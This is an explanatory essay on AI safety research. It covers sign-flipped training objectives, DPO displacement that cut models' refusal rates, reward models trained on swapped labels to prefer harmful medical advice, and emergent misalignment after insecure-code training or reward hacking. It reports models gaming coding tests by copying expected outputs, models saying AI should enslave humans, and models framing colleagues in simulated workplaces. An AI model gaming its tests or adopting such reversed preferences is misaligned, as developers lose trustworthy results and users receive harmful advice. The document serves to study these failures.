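Yudkowsky proposes that an early AGI should never contain a full account of human values, and especially not of the things people would consider worse than death. Its operators would give it limited tasks and a general instruction to avoid side effects, apart from those they had approved. The general instruction would cover terrible side effects without having to describe them. Flipping the sign of that objective might produce an AGI that changes the world as much as it can and kills everyone, but nothing in the objective would direct it towards torture.

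He doesn't ask for the same distance from ordinary catastrophes, because he thinks it impossible. Anything powerful enough to save the world is close to something that could destroy it, just as a calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is close to one that gets −34. We can only try to prevent the error. Outcomes worse than death are a much smaller set, so designers can stay well clear of them.

Anything that identifies the best outcomes also identifies the worst, so an early AGI should not try to learn all human values. Learning from human labels could still be acceptable if the labellers gave death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". For GPT-2, this would have meant rating explicit text no lower than mildly gloomy text. Training with the flipped sign would then not have favoured explicit text over gloomy text, but training with the correct sign would not have discouraged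 explicit text any more than gloomy text, which is not what OpenAI wanted.

One reader objected beneath the Arbital article that an AGI with a single label for death and fates worse than death would not distinguish between them. It would therefore be no help if we were ever forced to choose between the two, and it would not grant a severely ill person's plea to die. Another reader doubted that anyone could learn what people value without learning what they disvalue, because values are comparative. To find out whether someone values being free of pain, for example, you have to compare that with being in pain.

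I think the second objection is largely right about reward models, which learn from comparisons and so always rank something last. The accuracy of the bottom of the ranking depends on what the raters saw, and designers can leave that part vague. This is harder now that reward models are usually built from language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about what people dread and may fill in what the comparisons leave out. Yudkowsky allows for something like this when he warns that a simple accident might still lead such a system to the true V.

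A general instruction to avoid side effects is also hard to write down. Yudkowsky's fictional piece *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* warns that "impact" is much easier to name than to define mathematically, and that an AI told to minimise it as far as possible might try to freeze the universe.

Some current training has the property he wants, though for other reasons. Developers often train models to reason by giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for an incorrect one. With the sign flipped, all wrong answers score equally well, so the model can satisfy the objective by writing "7" each time. Many of these recipes omit the KL term, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, so nothing in the objective would keep a reversed model fluent.

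### Can nearly correct be worse than nothing?

Brian Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, calls an AGI that is almost aligned with human values a "near miss", and argues that it could cause far more suffering than one that only maximises paperclips. His extreme example is a sign flip, but he thinks a milder case is slightly more realistic. In that case, people ask an AGI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but it gets the design of a happy mind a little wrong and creates enormous numbers of minds with severe mental illness. Their suffering would be much less concentrated than after a sign flip, because it would be a by-product and not the aim.

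A typing error can have the same effect as a flipped sign. In 2016 John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received a fake security warning that appeared to come from Google. An aide asked the campaign's IT staff whether it was real, and Charles Delavan replied that it was "a legitimate email". He said later that he had meant to type "illegitimate". The attackers got into the account. A correct reply would have prevented this, and so would an unintelligible one, because the damage, as with GPT-2, required a message that was fluent, authoritative and wrong in one place.

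Tomasik also offers a calculation. Suppose that by default the future will contain a fraction s of all the suffering that anyone could create, and that designers give an AGI the goal of minimising suffering. With probability p the sign flips and the AGI creates as much as possible. Otherwise it removes all of it. The expected change in suffering is

p(1 − s) − (1 − p)s = p − s,

so the goal does more harm than good whenever p is greater than s. If s is one in a million, as he supposes for illustration, a one-in-a-million chance of a flip is enough to cancel the benefit. The sum looks quite different for someone who wants to maximise a thing that is currently rare, such as paperclips, since a reversed AGI could destroy only the few that would otherwise exist.

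The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on two numbers that nobody knows. The calculation also assumes that an AGI without this goal would leave suffering at s, whatever else it did. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and does not conclude that concern about suffering is harmful on balance.

He applies the same idea to alignment research. The risk of a near miss is about zero with no research, because nobody is aiming at human values, and zero again with perfect research. It must peak somewhere in between, so more research could raise or lower the risk depending on which side of the peak we are on. He adds that this covers only near misses. A paperclip maximiser might simulate creatures in agony if that helped with its computations, and a nearly aligned AGI might know enough to avoid the worst of this. Particular errors, most clearly a sign flip, can therefore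 make a nearly correct system worse than nothing, but I don't think he has shown that this is true of nearly correct systems in general.

### How likely is a sign error?

A sign flip has happened at least once, at a leading company, and it would be surprising if it never happened again. The usual reply is that this is about the most visible bug a system could have, because a model trained towards the opposite of its purpose fails every test from early on, while it is still too weak to hide anything or resist being switched off. A single sample from the sign-flipped GPT-2 would have alarmed anyone who read it.

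This reply seems right in most cases, with two reservations. First, somebody has to check the system during training, and in 2019 nobody did until training had finished. Second, the reply works best for a system that learns its abilities and its goal together. GPT-2 could already write well when the reversed training began, because it had learned to write in an earlier stage, and developers still train language models in that order. If a later update to a capable system reversed its goal, there would be even less time to notice.

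A second reply is that a flip would be disastrous only if several conditions held together. The objective must describe human values accurately, the optimisation must work, and the error must reverse the part that encodes those values while sparing what keeps the system competent. Two of the three reversals in the table above produce nonsense. Flipping a bonus for exploring would produce an agent that avoids trying anything new, and random damage to an objective is far more likely to leave it unrelated to human values than opposed to them. If engineers cannot specify human values accurately, they have a serious problem, but a flipped sign is not the cause.

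The narrowness does protect against accidents, but it protects less as objectives improve, and not at all against someone who reverses a good objective on purpose. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) did this for research, training reward models on 1,000 pairs in which the harmful answer was marked as the better one.

The sign can also be wrong for individual answers. Many training algorithms compare an answer's score with the average for the same prompt, and make the answer more likely if the difference, called the advantage, is positive. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) attributes reward hacking to answers whose advantage has the wrong sign, so that training encourages what it should discourage. Its simplest experiment has eight possible answers and six features. The proxy and the true reward both give three of the features a weight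 of 1, but the proxy gives the other three a weight of 0.4, while the true reward gives them −0.1. Two of the answers have only those last three features, and the proxy ranks them highest although they are bad. The two lists of weights are only about 28 degrees apart, so this is a proxy with a loophole rather than a reversed objective, even though the sign is wrong for the answers that training ends up favouring.

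A total reversal seems very unlikely to make it into use. I worry more about a reversal confined to one component that matters only in rare situations, since ordinary tests might never cover those situations.

Both kinds of error are easy to check for. One way is to run pairs of answers with a known winner through the whole program, up to the number that the training algorithm maximises. Testing the reward model alone would have missed the GPT-2 bug, because the reward model was correct and the sign changed afterwards. Watching the reward model's average score would also have caught the bug. The team had scaled the score to average 0 for the original model, so training should have raised it. In the small example above, the average rises to about 1.9 with the correct signs and falls to about −2.5 with the reward reversed. A program that stopped training whenever the average stayed below zero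 could have ended the run while the team was asleep.

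## How can preference training reverse the preferences it was meant to teach?

Preference training can produce the opposite of what people chose even when every label is correct. The most common way of training a language model directly on comparisons controls only how likely the model is to give one answer in each pair relative to the other. Both answers can therefore become rarer while a third, sometimes with the opposite meaning, replaces them. Reversed labels are a separate problem, and a thousand of them on one subject were enough to make a good reward model prefer harmful advice on that subject and seven others.

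### A loss that controls only a gap

Many developers do without a separate reward model and train the language model on the comparisons themselves. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, set out the derivation. Under a KL penalty, as in the example about the GPT-2 bug, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. We can turn this round to find the reward for which a given policy would be the best one:

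r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Here π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, π_ref(y) is the starting model's probability, and Z is the rescaling factor. Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. If people preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the loss that training minimises is

−log σ(β log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))).

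This loss falls whenever the ratio of π(y⁺) to π(y⁻) rises, regardless of how large either probability is or how the probabilities of other answers change.

Suppose a model answers a question with "No" 64 per cent of the time, "Never" 32 per cent and "Yes" 4 per cent, and the label marks "No" as better than "Never".

| Stage | No | Never | Yes | Ratio of No to Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 64% | 32% | 4% | 2 |
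| What the designer expects | 77% | 19% | 4% | 4 |
| What training may do instead | 44% | 11% | 44% | 4 |
| The same after more training | 6% | 0.7% | 93% | 8 |

The second and third rows have exactly the same loss. The last row has the lowest loss, although the model nearly always gives the answer that nobody chose.

### From "Never" to "Yes"

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement". Earlier researchers had blamed it on long answers, large datasets or models that were too small. Razin and colleagues produced it by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. Each prompt was a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After a short round of training on the preferred words, they ran DPO ten times, each time on one randomly chosen prompt.

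The preferred word's probability fell every time during training. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 85 to 1 per cent, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", "Sure" fell from 98 to 39 per cent, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" rose. For some pairs of opposites, the drop was just as steep but harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", "Yes" fell from 99 to 3 per cent, but the words with notable gains were other forms of "yes", such as the lower-case version.

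The explanation lies in how a language model scores possible next tokens. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, h. Each token has a vector W, and its score is the inner product of W and h. The model exponentiates these scores and rescales them into probabilities. If the preferred and rejected tokens have vectors W⁺ and W⁻, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities is therefore (W⁺ − W⁻) · h. Moving h in the direction W⁺ − W⁻ raises this fastest, but it also raises the score of every other token whose vector points the same way.

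In a one-dimensional example, the vectors run from denial to agreement, with "Never" at −3, "No" at −2 and "Yes" at 2. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives +1, so training moves the hidden state towards agreement. For each unit it moves, the score of "Never" falls by 3, that of "No" falls by 2 and that of "Yes" rises by 2. "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" rises relative to both. The last two rows of the table come from moves of 0.69 and 1.39.

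Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, and training changes the vectors as well as the hidden state, but the principle is the same. Subtracting one word's vector from the other's cancels whatever they have in common. If the two words share a meaning, the remaining vector may have little to do with that meaning, or may point in the opposite direction.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues found that similarity between the hidden states matters too. They measure it with the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

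CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − |S⁺|²,

where S⁺ is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and S⁻ is the same for the rejected one. To test it, they trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking by CHES. The higher the scores in a group, the further the preferred answers fell in probability, and in the lowest-scoring groups they rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, predicted nothing useful.

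### Teaching a model to refuse

In a more worrying experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to increase refusals in two chat models that already refused most dangerous requests. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in a benchmark called SORRY-Bench, and a judge model marked each answer as a refusal or not. A refusal always beat an answer that complied. If both answers refused or both complied, a general-purpose reward model picked the winner.

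DPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. Refusal rates on unseen prompts fell by similar amounts. The researchers trained only for refusal, so the common trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drop.

The models were already fairly safe, so more than 70 per cent of the pairs contained two refusals. Learning to prefer one refusal to another is much like learning to prefer "No" to "Never". The labels were correct in that none ranked compliance above refusal, but most carried no information about whether to refuse. Breaking the ties at random gave similar results. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of two compliant answers.

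Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and refusal rates went up. Keeping up to 15 per cent also worked, but keeping more made refusal rates fall, as using all the pairs had. Adding a term that trains the model to imitate the preferred answer also prevented the fall, but raised refusals by less than filtering did.

Developers have used DPO successfully to improve how models follow instructions, which suggests that displacement is often harmless. It is dangerous when the two answers in most pairs are similar in the behaviour being trained, as they will be when someone tries to improve a model that already behaves well.

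### What later work added

DPO can lower the preferred answer's probability, a effect called displacement, even though its loss is derived from an objective with a KL penalty. Pipano and colleagues proved that the same loss also follows from a weaker objective, in which the penalty covers only the answers in the dataset, typically two per prompt. If t is an answer's probability divided by its starting probability, the penalty on that answer is proportional to t log t, which is smallest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. So if some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as both answers in it, the best policy for the weaker objective cuts both to 37 per cent of their starting probability or less. The proof shows that the loss permits displacement, but not that training must cause it. Replacing t log t with (log t)²/2, which is smallest at t = 1, removes the problem in theory. In the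 paper's experiments, the new loss reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

Displaced probability can also go to nonsense. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, trained 17 base models with a related loss that averages over an answer's tokens instead of summing over them, and 14 collapsed. One of them, Llama-2-7B, ranked the best answer first in 99.5 per cent of 600 unseen lists of driving decisions, but repeated the fragment "textt" when it had to write something itself.

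Training had shifted the hidden state by nearly the same vector at every position, in both preferred and rejected answers. In the collapsing models measured, the shift lowered the log-probability of both kinds of answer by 15 to 65 per token but changed the gap between them by less than 3, so it had little effect on the loss. Removing half of the shift's effect during generation stopped the repetition on all 60 test prompts, which is good evidence that the shift caused it.

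Ordinary DPO at its usual settings did not collapse in the same study. A separate reward model scored its text higher than the starting model's on 68 per cent of prompts. The loss that caused the collapse keeps widening the gap until it reaches about 42 per token, whereas DPO more or less stops at 0.3. Even so, across 17 training runs with various losses, the models that ranked unseen pairs most accurately tended to write the worst text (correlation −0.78). A developer who tests only ranking accuracy could miss both this failure and the loss of refusals.

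The same thing happens in reinforcement learning. GRPO, a popular algorithm, compares each answer's score with the average for the same prompt and makes below-average answers less likely. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that correct answers to maths problems sometimes became barely more likely, or less likely. The wrong answers to those problems were often nearly right, so penalising them also penalised steps they shared with the correct answers. But ignoring wrong answers altogether lowered average performance by 1.3 per cent.

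*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run for a model that uses a search engine. Between steps 60 and 120, correct answers became steadily less likely while the reward was still rising, and training collapsed soon afterwards. By step 140, about 60 per cent of wrong answers began with a correct search, which training then discouraged.

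### A thousand swapped labels

In all these cases the labels or rewards were correct. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Dhruv Puri and Nikhil Prakash deliberately swapped the labels. They trained two leading open reward models, one built on Llama-3.1-8B and the other on Qwen3-8B, each on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial answers in which the harmful answer was labelled as the better one.

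The harmful answers were plausible. In one pair, a parent asks what to do after a two-year-old's first seizure with a fever. The sound answer says a doctor needs to see the child that day, while the harmful one says there is usually no need to rush to hospital. Sound and harmful answers were about equally long and cautious, so the reward model could not simply learn to prefer a style. A different language model wrote the 799 test pairs, which covered the two training subjects and six others.

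| Training of the Llama reward model | Prefers harmful advice | Prefers harm on open-ended questions | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.5% | 83.8 |
| Politeness (control) | 9.5% | 0.1% | not reported |
| Medical, labels swapped | 87.6% | 17% | 78.5 |
| Financial, labels swapped | 97.6% | 37% | 79.0 |

The model preferred the harmful option in 86.0 per cent of pairs on other subjects after medical training, and in 97.3 per cent after financial training. The preference spread least from medicine to relationships, where the model chose the harmful option in 55 per cent of pairs. The Qwen model gave similar results on advice.

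The control used 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer answer in each pair counted as better. It shows that narrow training alone does not reverse the preference. The remaining 9.5 per cent may have arisen because the politer answers were also vaguer and more reassuring, as harmful advice often is.

RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, would hardly have revealed the problem. The reversed Llama models lost about 5 points overall and still beat the untouched Qwen model, which scored 77.9. Even their scores on the safety questions fell by only 6.6 and 11 points, from 96.3. The models had learned something narrower than a general preference for harm.

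The open-ended questions support the same conclusion. Eight of them, with 100 pairs each, asked things that might reveal a malicious character, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. The Llama model chose the harmful answer in only 17 per cent of pairs after medical training and 37 per cent after financial training. The figures for Qwen were 24 and 51 per cent. Results varied widely between questions. After financial training, Llama chose the harmful answer in 90 per cent of pairs for a question about a husband, 18 per cent for the ruler of the world and 3 per cent for historical figures. The reversal seems to have been more complete the closer a question came to asking for personal advice.

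### Ranking harm first without writing it

Puri and Prakash also trained the underlying language models on the same pairs. They counted a language model as preferring the harmful answer if it gave that answer a higher average log-probability per token. With DPO, Llama's rate of preferring the harmful answer rose from 24.8 per cent to between 67 and 71 per cent, while Qwen's rose from 22.5 per cent to only about 30. They conclude that reward models are more vulnerable. The gap is large, but the comparison is imperfect because reward models, unlike language models, are built to express such preferences.

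When the DPO-trained models answered the open-ended questions themselves, none of their 800 answers was misaligned, even though the Llama model usually ranked harmful advice above sound advice. This result mirrors the refusal experiment, in which training on labels that favoured refusal left models that complied more often.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give an even clearer example of a model that can rank answers it fails to write. They used a DPO-style loss to train a model to recognise routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. It picked the correct route in 99.3 per cent of unseen pairs but never wrote one. They also show that a separate reward model learns mostly through hidden states, whereas a language model's implied reward depends more on the particular words. That might explain why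 the lesson about medicine spread further in the reward models. The explanation is uncertain, though, because implied rewards did as well or better in their tests when the subject changed to maths or code.

### Compression, then rotation

A reward model computes its score from the hidden state h at the last token and a fixed scoring vector w:

r = w · h = |w| |h| cos α,

where α is the angle between the two. In these models the training barely changed w or the length of h, so the score depends almost entirely on the angle. Below 90 degrees it is positive and above 90 it is negative. The table gives the average angles for the Llama reward model, with the scores that follow from them in brackets. They are angles between vectors inside one model, unlike the angles between reward functions used earlier.

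| Training | Sound answers | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9° (30.1) | 92.8° (−7.0) |
| Politeness (control) | 89.9° (0.1) | 91.1° (−2.9) |
| Medical, labels swapped | 90.0° (0.0) | 89.0° (2.6) |
| Financial, labels swapped | 90.3° (−0.8) | 88.9° (2.8) |

All three kinds of training reduced the gap between harmful and sound answers from 15 degrees to little more than one. Puri and Prakash call this compression, and attribute it to narrow training of any kind because the politeness control shows it too. Only training on the swapped labels then rotated the harmful answers past the sound ones, towards the scoring vector. After 10 of the 63 training steps, the gap in the Llama model had shrunk by about 70 per cent, but the model still preferred the harmful answer in fewer than one pair in ten.

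Once the two kinds of answer lie so close together, a rotation of a few degrees is enough to reverse nearly every comparison. But compression may not be necessary, since DPO led the Llama language model to prefer the harmful answer in most pairs while moving the two kinds of answer further apart. Compression is also a poor warning sign, because harmless training on politeness produces it too.

### Which of the two is a reversed objective?

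The models in the refusal experiment refused less often after training than before, so the outcome was reversed. The training objective was not, because a model that refused more often could have reached an equally low loss.

Puri and Prakash reversed the specified objective in the labels, and the reward model trained on those labels learned the reversal. The Llama model's ranking is close to fully reversed on advice, where it agrees with informed people on only 2 to 12 per cent of pairs. On open-ended questions it still agrees with them on 63 to 83 per cent. The model also learned more than the labels specified. A model that preferred harm in medicine and sound advice everywhere else would have fitted the medical pairs just as well, so the preference for harm spread beyond medicine because of how the model generalised.

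Puri and Prakash did not train a language model against their reward models, so no outcome has reversed yet in this second case, and the effect of such training can only be inferred. Suppose β is 1 and a language model gives harmful advice once in 100 answers. The average lead of 3.56 points for harmful advice after financial training would multiply the odds by about 35, so the best policy would give harmful advice 26 per cent of the time. If the developer scaled the rewards up tenfold, to roughly their original spread, the best policy would almost always give harmful advice.

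Compression might therefore offer some protection. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model trains a language model slowly if it gives the likely answers nearly the same reward, however accurately it ranks them. But developers commonly normalise rewards, and GRPO divides them by their spread across the answers to each prompt, which would undo much of the compression. A bigger obstacle to learning harmful advice may be that a well-behaved model gives it so rarely that training has little to reinforce. Puri and Prakash cite work by Jørgenvåg and colleagues in which a short warm-up on examples overcame this.

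Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) provide the closest direct evidence in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained OpenAI's o3-mini with an AI grader that rewarded wrong answers. In three of four subjects the models learned to earn about the maximum reward, and some models also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. The grader was a language model following written instructions, not a trained reward model, but the result suggests that a language model can learn from a reversed scorer. Training with Puri and Prakash's reward models would most likely produce a model that gives bad advice on many subjects and behaves fairly normally elsewhere. A developer who tested it only on general conversation could easily miss the bad advice.

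## Does learning to exploit rewards make a language model broadly misaligned?

Some language models that learned to exploit their rewards then behaved badly in unrelated situations, while others learned similar tricks and otherwise changed little. The instructions a model receives during training seem to matter a great deal. Permission to cheat can stop the cheating from leading to wider misbehaviour, but teaching one model beforehand that cheating is acceptable made its behaviour worse. In the previous section, the labels or the grader favoured bad answers. A coding test with a loophole rewards only passing the test, so any wider misbehaviour must come from how the model generalises.

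### The insecure-code experiment

Researchers found the wider effect by accident. In early 2025 Jan Betley, of the nonprofit Truthful AI, and his colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with a program containing a security hole that nothing in the data pointed out. As expected, the trained model usually wrote insecure code (more than 80 per cent of the time, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026)). But when a researcher asked for its philosophical thoughts, it also said that AI should enslave humans.

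The model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions the team selected. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the rate was 5.9 per cent on a larger set, and that the original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. The team called the effect emergent misalignment.

The training had done more than stop the model refusing harmful requests, since models trained to comply with such requests gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often. The number of examples also mattered, since 500 different ones produced little misalignment, as The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, showed none unless the researchers asked it for code.

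The most informative comparison kept the insecure programs but had users ask for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Models trained on this version showed no broad misalignment in the original tests. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives the original team's explanation, that the request accounts for the bad code without any bad intent. When nobody has asked for a security hole, the code looks like the work of someone who wants to harm the user, and training may push the model towards behaving like such an author. This does not establish whether the model holds reversed values.

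### Cheating on tests that cannot be passed honestly

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to hack rewards can make a model broadly misaligned, as learning to write insecure code did with GPT-4o. GPT-4o learned by copying examples of code that was harmful in itself, whereas models learn reward hacking through reinforcement learning, and it need not harm anyone directly. Anthropic's models learned to hack the company's own coding environments and then cooperated with malicious users in unrelated tests. Telling the models during training that hacking was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, reduced the misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, according to Dubiński and colleagues. Anthropic has since used the technique in training its Claude models.

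Outsiders can't rerun that experiment, because the models and environments are private. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, built an open version. They gave 103 programming problems incorrect tests, so that a model could pass only by cheating, for instance by copying the expected outputs into its program. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on these problems for 24 steps with GRPO, using a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the task) that described the available hacks. By the end, the models that learned to hack did so almost every time.

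Their misalignment score is the average of ten numbers, and higher is worse. Eight are ratings from an automated auditor, which tests the model in 101 scenarios for behaviours such as deceiving users and helping with harmful requests. The other two are the model's rates of misconduct in two simulated workplaces, one testing how it reacts to being monitored and the other testing whether it would frame a colleague.

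Jose and Stastny trained five models in each prompt-only condition. Misalignment rose as models learned to hack, with no such rise in runs where the model never learned to. Those runs were not a random sample, so a version of the environment with the loopholes closed is a better control. Misalignment was also lower after training in that version, which suggests that hacking caused the misalignment, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

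Inoculation also worked here. One added instruction told the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. Another asked it to hack whenever it could, because this would help developers understand their environments, and described hacking as aligned behaviour in this case. The inoculated models still learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were about the same as those of models that had never learned to hack.

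### Documents that made things worse

A prompt helps only if the developer controls the training in which the model learns to hack. Jose and Stastny therefore tried to inoculate Llama in advance, with about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find and fix flaws. One is a fictional magazine article dated 2035 that begins with the boat-racing agent and ends by praising it. They mixed the documents with an equal number of ordinary ones, trained Llama on the mixture, and ran the same reinforcement learning four times.

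The documents appeared to have worked. Llama now described reward hacking favourably, kept to this view when another model argued against it, and rated its own hacked programs more highly than the original Llama did. Yet after it learned to hack, its four misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, while the five scores for models that had learned to hack with neither documents nor permission ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. If the nine scores were divided between the groups at random, the chance that the group of four would get the four highest is 1 in 126 (p = 0.008).

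Part of the difference existed before any hacking. In the monitoring scenario, the documents alone raised the rate of misconduct from about 0 to about 0.9, which adds about 0.09 to an average of ten numbers. The comparison is more informative without this scenario, since critics have called it unrealistic and the researchers can't fully explain the jump.

| Average without the monitoring scenario | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to hack |
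|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 |
| Llama trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 |

Hacking raised the score by 0.033 for ordinary Llama and by 0.134 for the document-trained version. Training the document-trained version with the loopholes closed brought its score to 0.334, so hacking accounts for roughly 0.1 of the 0.134 rise. The effect on ordinary Llama is modest by this measure, since training on the documents alone raised the score by as much as learning to hack did.

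Jose and Stastny think that Llama had already learned from its original training text to associate reward hacking with bad behaviour, and that the documents were too weak to break that association and may even have strengthened it. To support this, they trained Llama on another 19,000 documents claiming that AI systems that hack rewards prefer consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. Learning to hack then made this model much more consequentialist, whereas it barely changed ordinary Llama's ethical reasoning. Apparently, documents can create a new association more easily than they can remove an old one.

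The documents may also have failed because of their content. The magazine article praises systems that find a loophole and tell their developers about it. It doesn't praise exploiting the loophole to earn the reward, which is what the model does in the coding tests. The prompts, by contrast, permitted exactly what the model went on to do. The researchers suggest that documents about the specific hacks might have worked better. They also tested only one model and one environment, so the failure may not extend to larger or better-designed sets of documents.

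### How permission could keep a behaviour narrow

The best-developed explanation of inoculation comes from supervised training, in which a model imitates examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without inoculation, the model learned both habits and carried them over to unrelated questions. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once the instruction was removed, but still often used capitals. When they inoculated against capitals instead, the model often answered in Spanish but without the capitals.

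They suggest that the prompt makes the behaviour less surprising, so training has less to change. If a model gives an answer with probability p, imitation training minimises −log p, which raises that answer's score by an amount proportional to 1 − p. Suppose a model answers an English question in Spanish 1 per cent of the time, but 95 per cent when told to. The increase is then proportional to 0.99 without the instruction and 0.05 with it, about 20 times smaller. Whatever the model does learn may also depend on the instruction being present.

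The prompt has to describe the behaviour. For insecure code, Tan and colleagues found that a prompt saying the model's code often contained subtle errors worked, but a nearly identical prompt that didn't mention errors did not. In another test, they first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and the prompt "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish.

The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated emergent misalignment from insecure code. It also worked for examples of reward hacking and for a dataset of unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. These tastes are not obviously malicious, but the researchers suggest that the model treats them as a sign of ill will, which the prompt accounts for.

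Surprise can't fully explain the misalignment that follows reward hacking. Jose and Stastny's document-trained model was already more inclined to hack, and nearly every run was hacking after 10 to 15 steps, sooner and more reliably than ordinary Llama. Hacking must have been less surprising to this model, yet it ended up more misaligned. How a model interprets the behaviour also seems to matter.

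### Models that hack and otherwise behave normally

Attempts to reproduce Anthropic's result with openly available models have produced much weaker effects. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes training four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters at the UK's AI Security Institute. The models learned to hack under most settings, even though the prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them. In the four most misaligned of these runs, the average rate of misaligned behaviour was between 4.0 and 6.4 per cent, and much of it came from one or two scenarios.

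The rates were higher in some models that had learned about the hacks from synthetic documents. One averaged 12.8 per cent, including 65 per cent in the scenario about framing a colleague. Two of the four models also became more misaligned after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning, although the documents were neutral on whether hacking was good or bad. This makes it less likely that the early rise in Jose and Stastny's experiment was specific to one model or one set of documents.

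Golechha and colleagues saw no benefit from inoculation prompting. In two scenarios, the highest misalignment rates came from models with permission to hack. However, the test was small, with one run for each of six prompts on a single 7-billion-parameter model. It also used a KL penalty, and their later runs suggested that removing the penalty increases misalignment, so the penalty may have left little for inoculation to reduce. According to a reply beneath their post, the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to draw conclusions. Jose and Stastny's five runs per condition are better evidence that inoculation can work, at least for their model.

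Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, more seriously challenge the idea that reward hacking generally spreads into broader misalignment. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on varied coding environments without any documents or hints about the hacks. Both models learned to hack, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. After training, the models also hacked more in some unfamiliar environments and chased scores more readily, but broad misalignment stayed at around 1 per cent or less in most tests. The only scenario with a higher rate was one that Kimi had sometimes failed before training.

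They then tried to increase the misalignment by telling the models that hacking was evil and must never be done. The models soon went back to hacking, and the misalignment tests showed almost no change. So breaking an explicit prohibition does not always increase misalignment, even though permission to hack can reduce it.

Both models could become broadly misaligned, because they did so after supervised training like that in the insecure-code experiment. Yudelson and Ivanov think their models may have learned a set of separate tricks rather than come to see themselves as cheats. The hacks were more varied than those in most earlier work, and no document or prompt had grouped them together as reward hacking. But the researchers also acknowledge that their training may have been too weak, and Anthropic's environments were probably varied too.

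A commenter on their post reported that several unpublished attempts to produce emergent misalignment by teaching models to reward hack had also failed. This is hearsay, but if true, the published record makes the effect look more common than it is.

### Misalignment that appears only in familiar settings

A model that answers ordinary questions well can still be misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues found that several common remedies leave models conditionally misaligned, meaning they behave well in general but badly when a prompt resembles their training data. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes. The 20 per cent that contained fish also contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user mentioned a road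 trip.

They found the same pattern with insecure code. To imitate the training data, they asked the models to answer in a code template or presented the questions as material for a class.

| Remedy | Model | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | With prompts resembling training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four harmless examples mixed in for every insecure one | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 10,000 harmless examples afterwards | GPT-4o | Close to 0 | 0.4% |
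| A legitimate reason in each request | GPT-4.1 | Close to 0 | 7.1% |

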